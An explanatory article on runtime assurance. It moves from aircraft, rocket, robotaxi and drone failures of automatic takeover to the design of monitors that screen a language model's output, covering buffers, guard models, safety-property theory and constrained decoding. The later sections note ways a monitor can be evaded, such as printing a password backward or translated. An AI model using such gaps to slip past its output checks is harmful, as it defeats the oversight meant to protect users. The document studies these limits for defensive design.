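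Air traffic control had not allowed the planned checks in general airspace, so the crew shortened the flight and did the checks they could. On the way back to Perpignan in southern France, they slowed the jet at about 3,000 feet above the sea to show that the protection would prevent a stall. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to stay in the air, but the frozen sensors still showed the smaller angle from earlier in the flight, so the protection did not act and the aircraft stalled. The automatic trim had set the tail to hold the nose up, and the crew did not reset it by hand when they tried to recover. The French accident investigation bureau's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* reports that nobody survived the crash into the sea.

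The same fault had opposite effects because the aircraft were flying at different speeds. The frozen reading triggered a needless takeover in fast flight, where it was above the threshold, and concealed a real stall in slow flight, where it was below. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper on the investigation, points out that the XL crew were demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. A check has to allow for the protection failing, so the crew should have been high enough to recover from a stall without it. The European Union has since adopted specific rules for check flights after maintenance.

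### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are relevant to runtime assurance because an automatic function overrode the pilots in response to a measurement. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the tail to lower the nose when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Unlike a Simplex architecture, MCAS did not check whether the pilots could still keep the aircraft safe, and it did not hand control to a verified fallback. The pilots continued to fly while MCAS worked against them.

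The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots raised it again, until the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, that crew's report of the defect was incomplete, and nobody corrected the fault. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after MCAS again responded to a false reading, killing all 157 people on board.

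Boeing had relied on the pilots to correct any MCAS error. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says the company followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing also had not considered how repeated false activations would affect a crew. Pilots could stop MCAS for good by switching off the electric trim, but they first had to recognize the problem. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS, as Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash* notes.

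Regulators worldwide grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the United States allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and pilots can always counteract it by pulling on the control column. Pilots now practice for such failures in a simulator.

### Ariane 501 and common-cause failure

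A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several parts that are meant to back each other up. The frozen sensors are one example, and the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket is a clearer one. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence and at an altitude of about 3,700 meters (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

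The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measure movement and orientation. One supplied data to the main computer, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software. According to BTW Media, part of that software came from the older Ariane 4 and aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 5 it had no purpose after liftoff, but it kept running. It converted a measurement related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the measurement became too large to convert.

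The software had no protection against this error, and its designers had specified that a unit should shut down if such an error occurred. The backup unit shut down first, so there was nothing to switch to when the active unit shut down about one data cycle later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the engine nozzles swiveled to their extreme positions, which turned the rocket sharply and tore it apart. The self-destruct system worked correctly.

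The shutdown rule would have made sense for a random hardware fault, because the faulty unit stops and the healthy one takes over. But identical units with the same design error fail in the same way when given the same input.

Common causes greatly reduce reliability even when they account for only some failures. Suppose each of two parts fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both parts fail on about one flight in a million. If 10 percent of each part's failures also disable the other, both fail on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Engineers call this percentage the beta factor. When two identical programs receive the same input, the beta factor for a design error is close to 100 percent, so the backup is almost useless.

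The Simplex architecture reduces this risk because its fallback is a different and simpler design. Some risk remains if the two controllers use the same sensors or rest on the same mistaken requirement. The Qantas computers show how this can happen even when separate teams write the software. Sha's calculation in favor of a simple backup assumed that the controllers fail independently, so a designer who relies on it also has to look for shared causes of failure.

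Engineers could have discovered the Ariane error on the ground. According to BTW Media, the specification for the inertial units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and the full-system tests used simulated output instead of real units. The Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function after liftoff and testing the whole system with as much real equipment as possible. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate rather than shut down. Shutting down a unit is not a safe fallback in flight because a rocket cannot stop in midair.

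### Air France 447 and the unprepared crew

A handover can also fail when the monitor is right. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew as the fallback, and the computers changed to alternate law, which has no automatic protection against a stall. This was a reasonable response, since an autopilot with a wrong airspeed can do serious harm.

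The captain had left the cockpit for a rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude or handle unreliable airspeed, and neither called for the procedure for that fault. The jet was in level flight when they took over, but investigators found that "inappropriate control inputs" destabilized the flight path, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside its safe range of speeds and angles. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never recovered. Within four and a half minutes, the aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew members, as AeroSafety World (2012) reports.

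The warning may have added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

When the fallback is a human crew, the size of the recovery region depends on their training and on whether they understand what has happened. A crew that loses the autopilot and reliable airspeed readings in level flight can recover if it knows which pitch and engine power to set. The co-pilots of Flight 447, flying in the dark without that training, could not. The Qantas captain also lost the autopilot and received false stall warnings, but his standby instruments gave correct readings, and he flew by hand to a safe landing.

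Within months of the accident, regulators made airlines replace the A330's most vulnerable airspeed probes. The BEA's final report made 25 new safety recommendations and criticized both the cockpit design and the pilots' actions, according to Dawn. Airline pilots in Europe and the United States must now train to prevent and recover from stalls and other loss of control, including at high altitude.

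### Types and frequency of failure

The accidents and incidents fall into five types. Some belong to more than one, because a wrong measurement is much more dangerous when the crew cannot overrule the response to it.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong state estimate | The system takes over because of a false reading | Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829, Boeing 737 MAX |
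| Silent monitor | The danger is real, but the system does not respond | XL Airways 888T |
| Common-cause failure | One cause disables parts that should back each other up | Ariane 501, the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa and XL flights |
| Unprepared fallback | Control passes to someone or something that cannot use it | Air France 447 |
| Takeover that cannot be overruled | The operator cannot stop a wrong intervention in time | Qantas 72 for about two seconds; Lufthansa 1829 in EASA's worst case; Boeing 737 MAX in practice |

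Accident reports cannot be used to estimate how often automatic takeover fails, because investigators rarely examine the takeovers that work. They also miss many harmless faults. In September 2006, two years before the Qantas accident, the same air data unit on the same aircraft sent false values for half an hour. The computers filtered them out, and the flight continued normally. Maintenance staff realigned and tested the unit, found nothing wrong and put it back into service. The ATSB considered this reasonable, since faults in a single unit are common and seldom affect a flight.

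The investigators did calculate how often such dives happen. The Qantas accident was the only known one in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, which is within the limit of one in ten million hours that applied to a failure of this severity. But a single event is too little data for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about one in a billion hours and one in five million. The calculation also doesn't show what share of the protection's interventions were wrong, because nobody counted the correct ones. After the Lufthansa incident, the BFU collected analyses from several sources on how often sensors had become stuck on past flights, but the sources used different methods, which the BFU did not fully know.

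## How has automatic takeover failed in driverless cars, drones and robots?

Unlike a rocket or an airliner in flight, a driverless car can stop as its fallback. The industry calls a safe stop a minimal risk condition, which the standard SAE J3016 describes as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this term overstates what the standard requires. The risk does not have to be minimal, and the standard excludes safety from its scope.

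### Cruise: the wrong fallback after a collision

On October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was driving through an intersection in San Francisco when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

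The pull-over was a safety maneuver. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software wrongly recorded a side impact and pulled the car over.

According to Koopman, the software had last correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. The car's body then hid much of her from its laser sensors. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. On Qantas Flight 72, a false reading triggered an unnecessary takeover. The robotaxi did need a fallback, but it misjudged the collision and chose the wrong one. A design with several fallbacks has to choose the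 right one as well as switch at the right time.

A much simpler check limited the harm, even though the software still had not detected that anyone was under the car. The trapped pedestrian caused a wheel to slip, the software detected that the car was not moving as commanded, and the car slowed to a stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

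Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have stayed still until they had assessed the situation, and suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in the same situation, and recalled all 950 copies of the old version. It estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is about 5 to 39 percent, so a single one neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

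Much of the evidence comes from investigations that Cruise commissioned, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Employees tried to show the officials a full video, but poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three meetings. They said they had discussed the dragging with the city's transport, police and fire departments, but they did not point it out to the state and federal regulators they met that day. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased business by then.

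### Waymo: too many requests for help

Waiting for remote help is a good fallback only if the help arrives. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

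Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

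Suppose each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. Two people can handle that. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the fleet needs 100 people. On the Airbus jets, one cause disabled the sensors themselves by freezing them. The Waymo cars could get into trouble without any part breaking, because one cause made many of them request the same limited help at once. Testing a single car would not have revealed this problem.

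Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. In December 2025 it said it was giving all its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and update its training for first responders. The software change reduces the load on remote staff but relies more on the car's own decisions. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

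A monitor enforces only the rules its designers gave it, so one that checks only for collisions will not flag a stationary car that is blocking a fire engine. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) measured this limitation in a driving simulator. The car received faulty high-level commands that skipped required checkpoints, led into restricted areas or used up the time and fuel allowed for the trip. Over 108 runs, it completed its mission 44 percent of the time, both without any safeguard and with a Simplex safeguard that checked only driving safety. The Simplex safeguard detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the completion rate to 73 percent. It needed explicit rules about checkpoints, areas and budgets, which are easier to write for a simulated trip than for everything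 expected of a taxi in a city.

### Uber: a delay to prevent false alarms

On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the car's own data:

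| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification alternated between vehicle, bicycle and "other"; no predicted path crossed the car's |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognized an emergency and began a one-second delay |
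| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the delay, called action suppression, because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software classed a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a sharper onset of braking than the software allowed. It then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it could still prevent a collision after that second, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

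Auto GCAS also waits to avoid needless takeovers, but it acts while its pull-up can still succeed. Uber's software began its delay only when the situation required more braking than it was allowed to use. By then the car was outside the recovery region of its automatic fallback, and only the operator could help.

The delay was only one cause of the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the delay began. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. Earlier braking would have prevented the crash. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away, and moderate braking of less than 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The software did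 not brake then because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The NTSB found that switching off these systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's systems available again and changed its own software to keep the tracking history of reclassified objects and to allow hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

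That left the operator as the fallback. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. It called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about this complacency. The NTSB described a similar failure in a later crash in Philadelphia, where the driver of a partly automated Ford did not react to stopped vehicles ahead, probably in part because of overreliance on the automation. The driver was also impaired and traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

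### Alauda Airspeeder: an untested path to the fallback

The last resort for a drone in trouble may be a deliberate crash. The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II was a 95 kg, radio-controlled model of a planned flying race car. On July 4, 2019, its makers demonstrated it to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. Just over a minute after takeoff, the pilot lost control. A colleague operated the kill switch, which should have stopped the motors, but it didn't work. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered controlled airspace used by flights waiting to land at Gatwick Airport. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field 40 meters from occupied houses without hurting anyone.

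The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, so a fault in the main radio link would not automatically disable it. But the report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), describes several weaknesses:

- The relay kept the flight controller powered unless the kill switch actively cut it off. If the switch lost its own power, the drone flew on.
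- Radio communication went only one way. If the link failed, nobody would know until someone tried to use it.
- Someone had to type a command into a laptop, with the transmitter's bare electronics hanging from a cable.
- The onboard circuit used loose jumper wires on a prototyping board, and the failure of any one of them could disable the switch.

If the main radio link failed, the flight controller leveled the drone and held the throttle at the last command, so a drone that was climbing could keep climbing. The drone had no satellite positioning or automatic return, so the kill switch was the only backup.

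The AAIB's *Final Report UAV vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK 4 July 2019* (2021) describes a drone crash in which the pilot lost control for reasons investigators could not establish. The pilot said the kill switch had passed its test before the flight. Investigators found its relay and a power lead detached in the wreckage, and the switch worked every time after they reattached both.

Even a working kill switch would have protected the guests only if someone had used it quickly. The UK Civil Aviation Authority had limited the drone to 11 m/s and a height of 20 meters. If it lost power at those limits, it would fall for about two seconds and travel 22 meters forward, ignoring air resistance. To bring it down within the 45-meter safety zone, someone had to cut the power within 2.1 seconds of the drone entering that zone. The company's documents gave a maximum display speed of 16.7 m/s, which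 would have reduced that time to 0.7 seconds. European guidance that came into use later assumes a human reaction time of two seconds. The authority's calculation allowed no reaction time, and its staff had not inspected the drone before approving the flight.

Designers can make the motors run only while a regular signal arrives, so that losing the link stops them. On a drone, however, a brief radio dropout could then cause a crash. This kind of switch suits ground robots better because a needless stop usually does less damage.

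### Agents that learn to rely on the safeguard

In all these accidents, the primary controller behaved the same way with or without a safeguard. But a controller that learns while a safeguard protects it may come to depend on the safeguard. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible.

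Researchers trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. In the docking tasks, the agent started 100 to 150 meters from its target and had to come within 20 meters at less than 0.2 m/s. The safeguard enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached. The researchers compared two learning algorithms, four kinds of safeguard and several ways of training with or without them. They repeated each combination with ten random starting points because chance strongly affects what an agent learns. Each trained agent attempted its task 100 times with the safeguard on and 100 times with it off. An agent whose results fell sharply without the safeguard had become dependent on it.

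These are the success rates for one of the algorithms with a Simplex safeguard that simulates its fallback:

| Task | Penalty for triggering the safeguard in training | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

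The 2D docking agents trained without a penalty looked the most capable of the 2D agents until the researchers switched off the safeguard. This is partly because, when the safeguard replaced a dangerous command with a safe one, the training data paired the agent's original command with the result of the safe one. Dangerous commands therefore appeared to work, so training did little to discourage them. Penalizing each intervention discourages such commands, and it had the same benefit in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment.

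A penalty made dependence less likely but did not prevent it, as the drop from 73 to 46 percent shows. Results also varied between agents trained in the same way. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a safeguard always carries some risk of dependence, and that only chance determines which agents develop it. Dependence was more common with the algorithm that learns from its own current behavior than with the one that also learns from other data. Among the safeguards, a Simplex switch with a region computed in advance gave the best results. The researchers think this is because it intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more than a filter that keeps correcting it would.

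Overall, the agents that performed best without a safeguard had trained without one and been penalized for breaking safety rules. Training this way is acceptable in a simulation, where a crash does no damage. For training on real machines, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a safeguard and penalizing the agent for triggering it.

An agent that depends on its safeguard is still covered by the safety proof, which holds whatever the agent does, but it no longer provides a second layer of protection. If the safeguard fails, the agent is likely to fail too, and tests of the complete system will not show this because the safeguard hides the agent's mistakes.

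A more recent experiment shows why designers may still want an agent to use its safeguard. The agents chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, with longer waits saving communication. Removing the safeguard and its penalty cut the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a simulated quadrotor drone, which also kept less closely to its target state. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes this reliance as a benefit because the safeguard provides a floor that the agent "can leverage" in operation. The experiment removed the safeguard and the penalty together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from protection during use.

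## What are the state, the recovery region and the fallback when the output is text?

When the output is text, the switch's state is the token prefix, and the software that runs the language model holds an exact copy of it. The switch therefore avoids, at least for the text itself, a problem that has affected aircraft and cars. Frozen sensors gave flight computers false data about the aircraft, and the Cruise robotaxi misinterpreted its own collision.

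### The token prefix as the state

A guard for a physical machine has to perceive the world before it can judge whether the machine is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a guard for a self-driving car often needs machine learning just to recognize other vehicles, so engineers cannot fully verify the guard either. A text monitor reads the same tokens as the language model, without measurement error. It can also predict the result of a single step exactly, because adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix. The choice of token is random, but the monitor can see the choice before it takes effect.

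Unlike a moving car, a language model can also pause for as long as the monitor takes to run. If software checks every token before adding it to the output, the switch needs no safety margin for changes in the state between checks, though this slows the response.

However, the prefix leaves out much of what makes a response harmful. An explanation of how to open a lock without a key may go to a locksmith or a burglar. The user may have obtained the other half of a recipe in a separate conversation. The prefix also doesn't show what happens after someone acts on the text. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) list this problem among the limits of their method in *Edit Automata*, a theoretical study of software that monitors other programs. A monitor may fail to enforce a policy that depends on information it cannot access.

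Some policies cannot be checked from the record of one conversation, even a perfect record. Suppose a clinic's chatbot must not reveal who is a patient. The reply "I can't discuss that person" reveals that someone is a patient if the chatbot gives it only for actual patients. To judge the reply, one has to know what the chatbot would have written about someone else. Schneider shows in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor watching one run at a time cannot enforce this kind of policy exactly, though it can enforce a stricter one, such as requiring the same reply for every name.

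The other main difficulty is that a user may already have read or copied a message by the time the service deletes it. As with the artificial pancreas, the switch has to act before the harmful step, which here is releasing the text.

### Recoverable prefixes under three policies

A prefix is recoverable if the fallback can complete it safely. If the fallback is a second language model that samples its tokens, every ending it might produce has to be safe. The recovery region is the set of recoverable prefixes, and as with vehicles, it depends on both the rule and the fallback.

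Suppose a chatbot must never print the password "tulip-4821". The simplest fallback is to end the response, which always satisfies the rule if the password has not appeared yet. The recovery region is therefore as large as the constraint set, which is not the case for a moving car, and the switch can wait until the model is about to print the password's last character. But the rule is too weak, because it permits "tulip-482", and a reader could find the missing digit in ten guesses. A better rule would forbid more than, say, four consecutive characters of the password. Ending the response works for that rule too, but it has to happen before the fifth consecutive character.

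Stopping can also cause a violation. Suppose any response that gives a dose of a medicine must also give the daily maximum before it ends. The model has written "Take two tablets every four hours." The unfinished response has not broken the rule, but it will if it ends here. The prefix is therefore unrecoverable for a fallback that stops or appends a standard refusal. It is recoverable for a fallback that looks up the medicine and appends "Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours." But the warning won't reach the user if the response is already at its length limit or the user's connection fails right after the dose.

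A third rule might forbid giving working instructions for a dangerous task. Once the user has complete instructions, nothing the fallback adds, such as an apology or a warning, can make them less usable. The system therefore has to switch while an essential step is still missing, when the fallback can follow the rule just by ending the output.

In principle, this is the same situation as with the password, but nobody can say exactly which token turns a description into working instructions, whereas a short program can find the last character of a password. The answer may even depend on the reader, because a missing step that would stop a beginner may be obvious to a chemist. The prefix often does not show which of them is asking.

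### Buffers and delay

A buffer makes more prefixes recoverable because the fallback can delete text as well as add to it. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a design that holds the newest b tokens of a response in a buffer, hidden from the user. A guard model reads the user's request and the response so far, including the hidden tokens. If it classifies the response as unsafe, the software deletes the buffered tokens, rolls the language model back b tokens and generates a replacement.

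With a buffer, only the released part of the response has to be recoverable, and the hidden part may already contain a violation. For example, if a set of dangerous instructions becomes usable at token 200, a monitor without a buffer has to detect the danger before the user receives that token. With a 40-token buffer, the user receives token 200 only when the model has written token 240. Hu and colleagues ran a check every b/2 tokens, or every 20 in this example. Token 200 goes through two checks before release, and at the second one the guard model can also read the 20 tokens that follow it, which may make the danger much clearer.

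The buffer doesn't protect against a danger that the guard model can recognize only after the harmful text has been released. If the guard model needs 100 further tokens to identify what the instructions are for, the user has by then received the first 60 of them and everything before.

The user waits for b tokens at the start and another b tokens each time the software replaces the buffer. Between waits, text appears as fast as the model writes it. With a 40-token buffer and at most five replacements, the fastest method that Hu and colleagues compared had an average wait of about 57 tokens, which corresponds to 0.43 replacements per response. The requests came from a safety benchmark, so ordinary requests would probably trigger fewer replacements.

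At 50 tokens per second, the initial wait for 40 tokens is 0.8 seconds, and the wait for a whole response of 500 tokens would be 10 seconds. If the software held back the whole response, it could discard it and send a fixed refusal instead, so every prefix would be recoverable for all three policies. The service would still release any harmful response that the monitor wrongly approved.

### Which policies can a monitor enforce?

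Computer scientists studied these differences between policies long before language models. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as a sequence of states and a property as a set of permitted sequences. They distinguish two kinds of property:

- A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Every run that violates it has a finite beginning, often called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can put things right.
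- A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Every finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

In symbols, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a beginning σᵢ such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β. The password rule and the ban on dangerous instructions are safety properties. The dose rule is a liveness property, because a response that lacks the daily maximum can always be extended to include it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

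Schneider then asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the program. He described such monitors as security automata, simple machines that change state with each step of the program and halt it when they have no permitted transition. His example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, which allows everything. The first file read moves it to a second state, which has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send ends the program. An automaton for the password rule tracks how much of the password the latest characters match, and halts the model before it outputs the password's last character.

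Monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, because they have no information about what the program will do next and the program might end at any moment. If the run so far would violate the policy if it ended there, the monitor has to forbid it, even if later steps would have corrected the violation. Under the dose rule, such a monitor would have to halt the model before every dose that does not already have its maximum.

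A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program doesn't help, because time keeps passing. A chatbot that must answer within five seconds poses the same problem, because pausing to check its text uses up the time.

Schneider also warns that an automaton can fail to enforce its rule if the designer overlooks a relevant step. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. With text, there are too many ways to list. A model could print the password backward, put spaces between the characters or translate "tulip" into German, and an automaton that looks for the exact string would miss all of these.

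Ligatti and colleagues gave the monitor more options with edit automata, which can halt a program, suppress a step or insert one. The researchers require all output to obey the policy and the monitor to preserve the meaning of any run that was already acceptable. The policies such a monitor can enforce then depend on whether it may delay the program's steps.

In streaming without a buffer, the monitor has to pass on each acceptable step before it sees the next one. If the program can also take any steps in any order and end without notice, the monitor's extra powers don't help, and it can again enforce only safety properties. Under the dose rule, for example, the response might end after "Take two tablets every four hours", so the monitor has to insert the daily maximum at once. But if the model was about to write the maximum itself, the monitor has altered an acceptable response.

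Language models make this easier because they mark the end of a response with a special token. The monitor can wait for that token and insert the daily maximum only if the response still lacks it. Ligatti and colleagues prove that inserting steps does help when the program's possible runs are suitably restricted. In their example, every run acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and then releases it, and the policy requires at least one use. The monitor waits for the release and inserts a use before it if there has been none. For a chatbot, this works only if every response ends with the token rather than being cut off by a lost connection.

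A monitor that may hold steps back can enforce any property of finite runs that a program can check and that doing nothing satisfies. It withholds everything until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases all of it at once. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, customers in a market must pay for the apples they take. The monitor holds back the taking of the apples until the payment arrives, then lets both through together. A text monitor could likewise hold back a dose until the model has written the maximum dose. If the response ends without the maximum, the user never sees the dose.

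This result is the theoretical case for buffers, but it requires a program that can decide whether a text obeys the policy. Such a program is easy to write for a policy against revealing a password, but nobody has one for a policy against dangerous instructions. For that kind of policy, holding back the whole response gives the monitor more evidence but doesn't guarantee that it will catch every violation.

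Some steps cannot be delayed. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extend the theory to programs that may run forever and give the example of an email. A monitor cannot pretend to send it, wait for the reply and then decide whether it should have been sent. The same applies to a chatbot that has to ask for a patient's weight before suggesting a dose, because the user has to see the question before the conversation can continue.

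### Constrained decoding

For some formal rules, software can work out whether a prefix is recoverable. Programs and data files have to follow strict rules of form, and a method called constrained decoding enforces such rules while the model writes. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define it in terms of a language L, which is the set of all valid finished texts. The prefix language of L contains every text that some continuation turns into a member of L:

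Lᵖ = {s : there is an s′ such that ss′ is in L}

This is the recovery region for an ideal fallback that finds a valid ending whenever one exists. A program called a completion engine tests whether a text belongs to Lᵖ. An ordinary compiler, which translates finished programs into a form a computer can run, can't do this because it tests for membership in L and so rejects unfinished programs.

Generation then works as follows:

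1. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one.
2. If the token marks the end, the software accepts it only if the text is already a member of L.
3. For any other token, the completion engine tests whether the text with that token added still has a valid ending. If so, the software adds the token.
4. If the software rejects a token, it sets that token's probability to zero and samples again from the rest.

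The proof is the same induction as for the one-step rule. The text starts inside the prefix language, and every accepted token keeps it there. An allowed token always exists, because a completable text has a valid next character and the model's vocabulary includes all common single characters. The software filters the model's own choices, much as a barrier-function filter does with commands, and never switches to a separate fallback.

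Mündler and colleagues applied this to TypeScript, a programming language in which every value has a type, such as number or text. In one of their examples, a program has defined "num" as a number, and the model has just written "parseInt(num". The function parseInt takes text, so the model has to convert the number to text first. The table compares a filter that checks only grammar with one that also checks types.

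| Possible continuation | Grammar only | Grammar and types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Reject | Reject | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Accept | Reject | It turns "num" into "number", a name the program has not defined |
| `()` | Accept | Reject | A program cannot call a number as if it were a function |
| `, 10)` | Accept | Reject | parseInt would receive a number instead of text |
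| `.toString()` | Accept | Accept | It converts the number to text |

Without the type filter, CodeLlama 34B wrote ", 10)", and the program did not compile. With the filter, it wrote ".toString()". The completion engine searches through types to find that "num" can still lead to text, since a number has a toString function that returns text.

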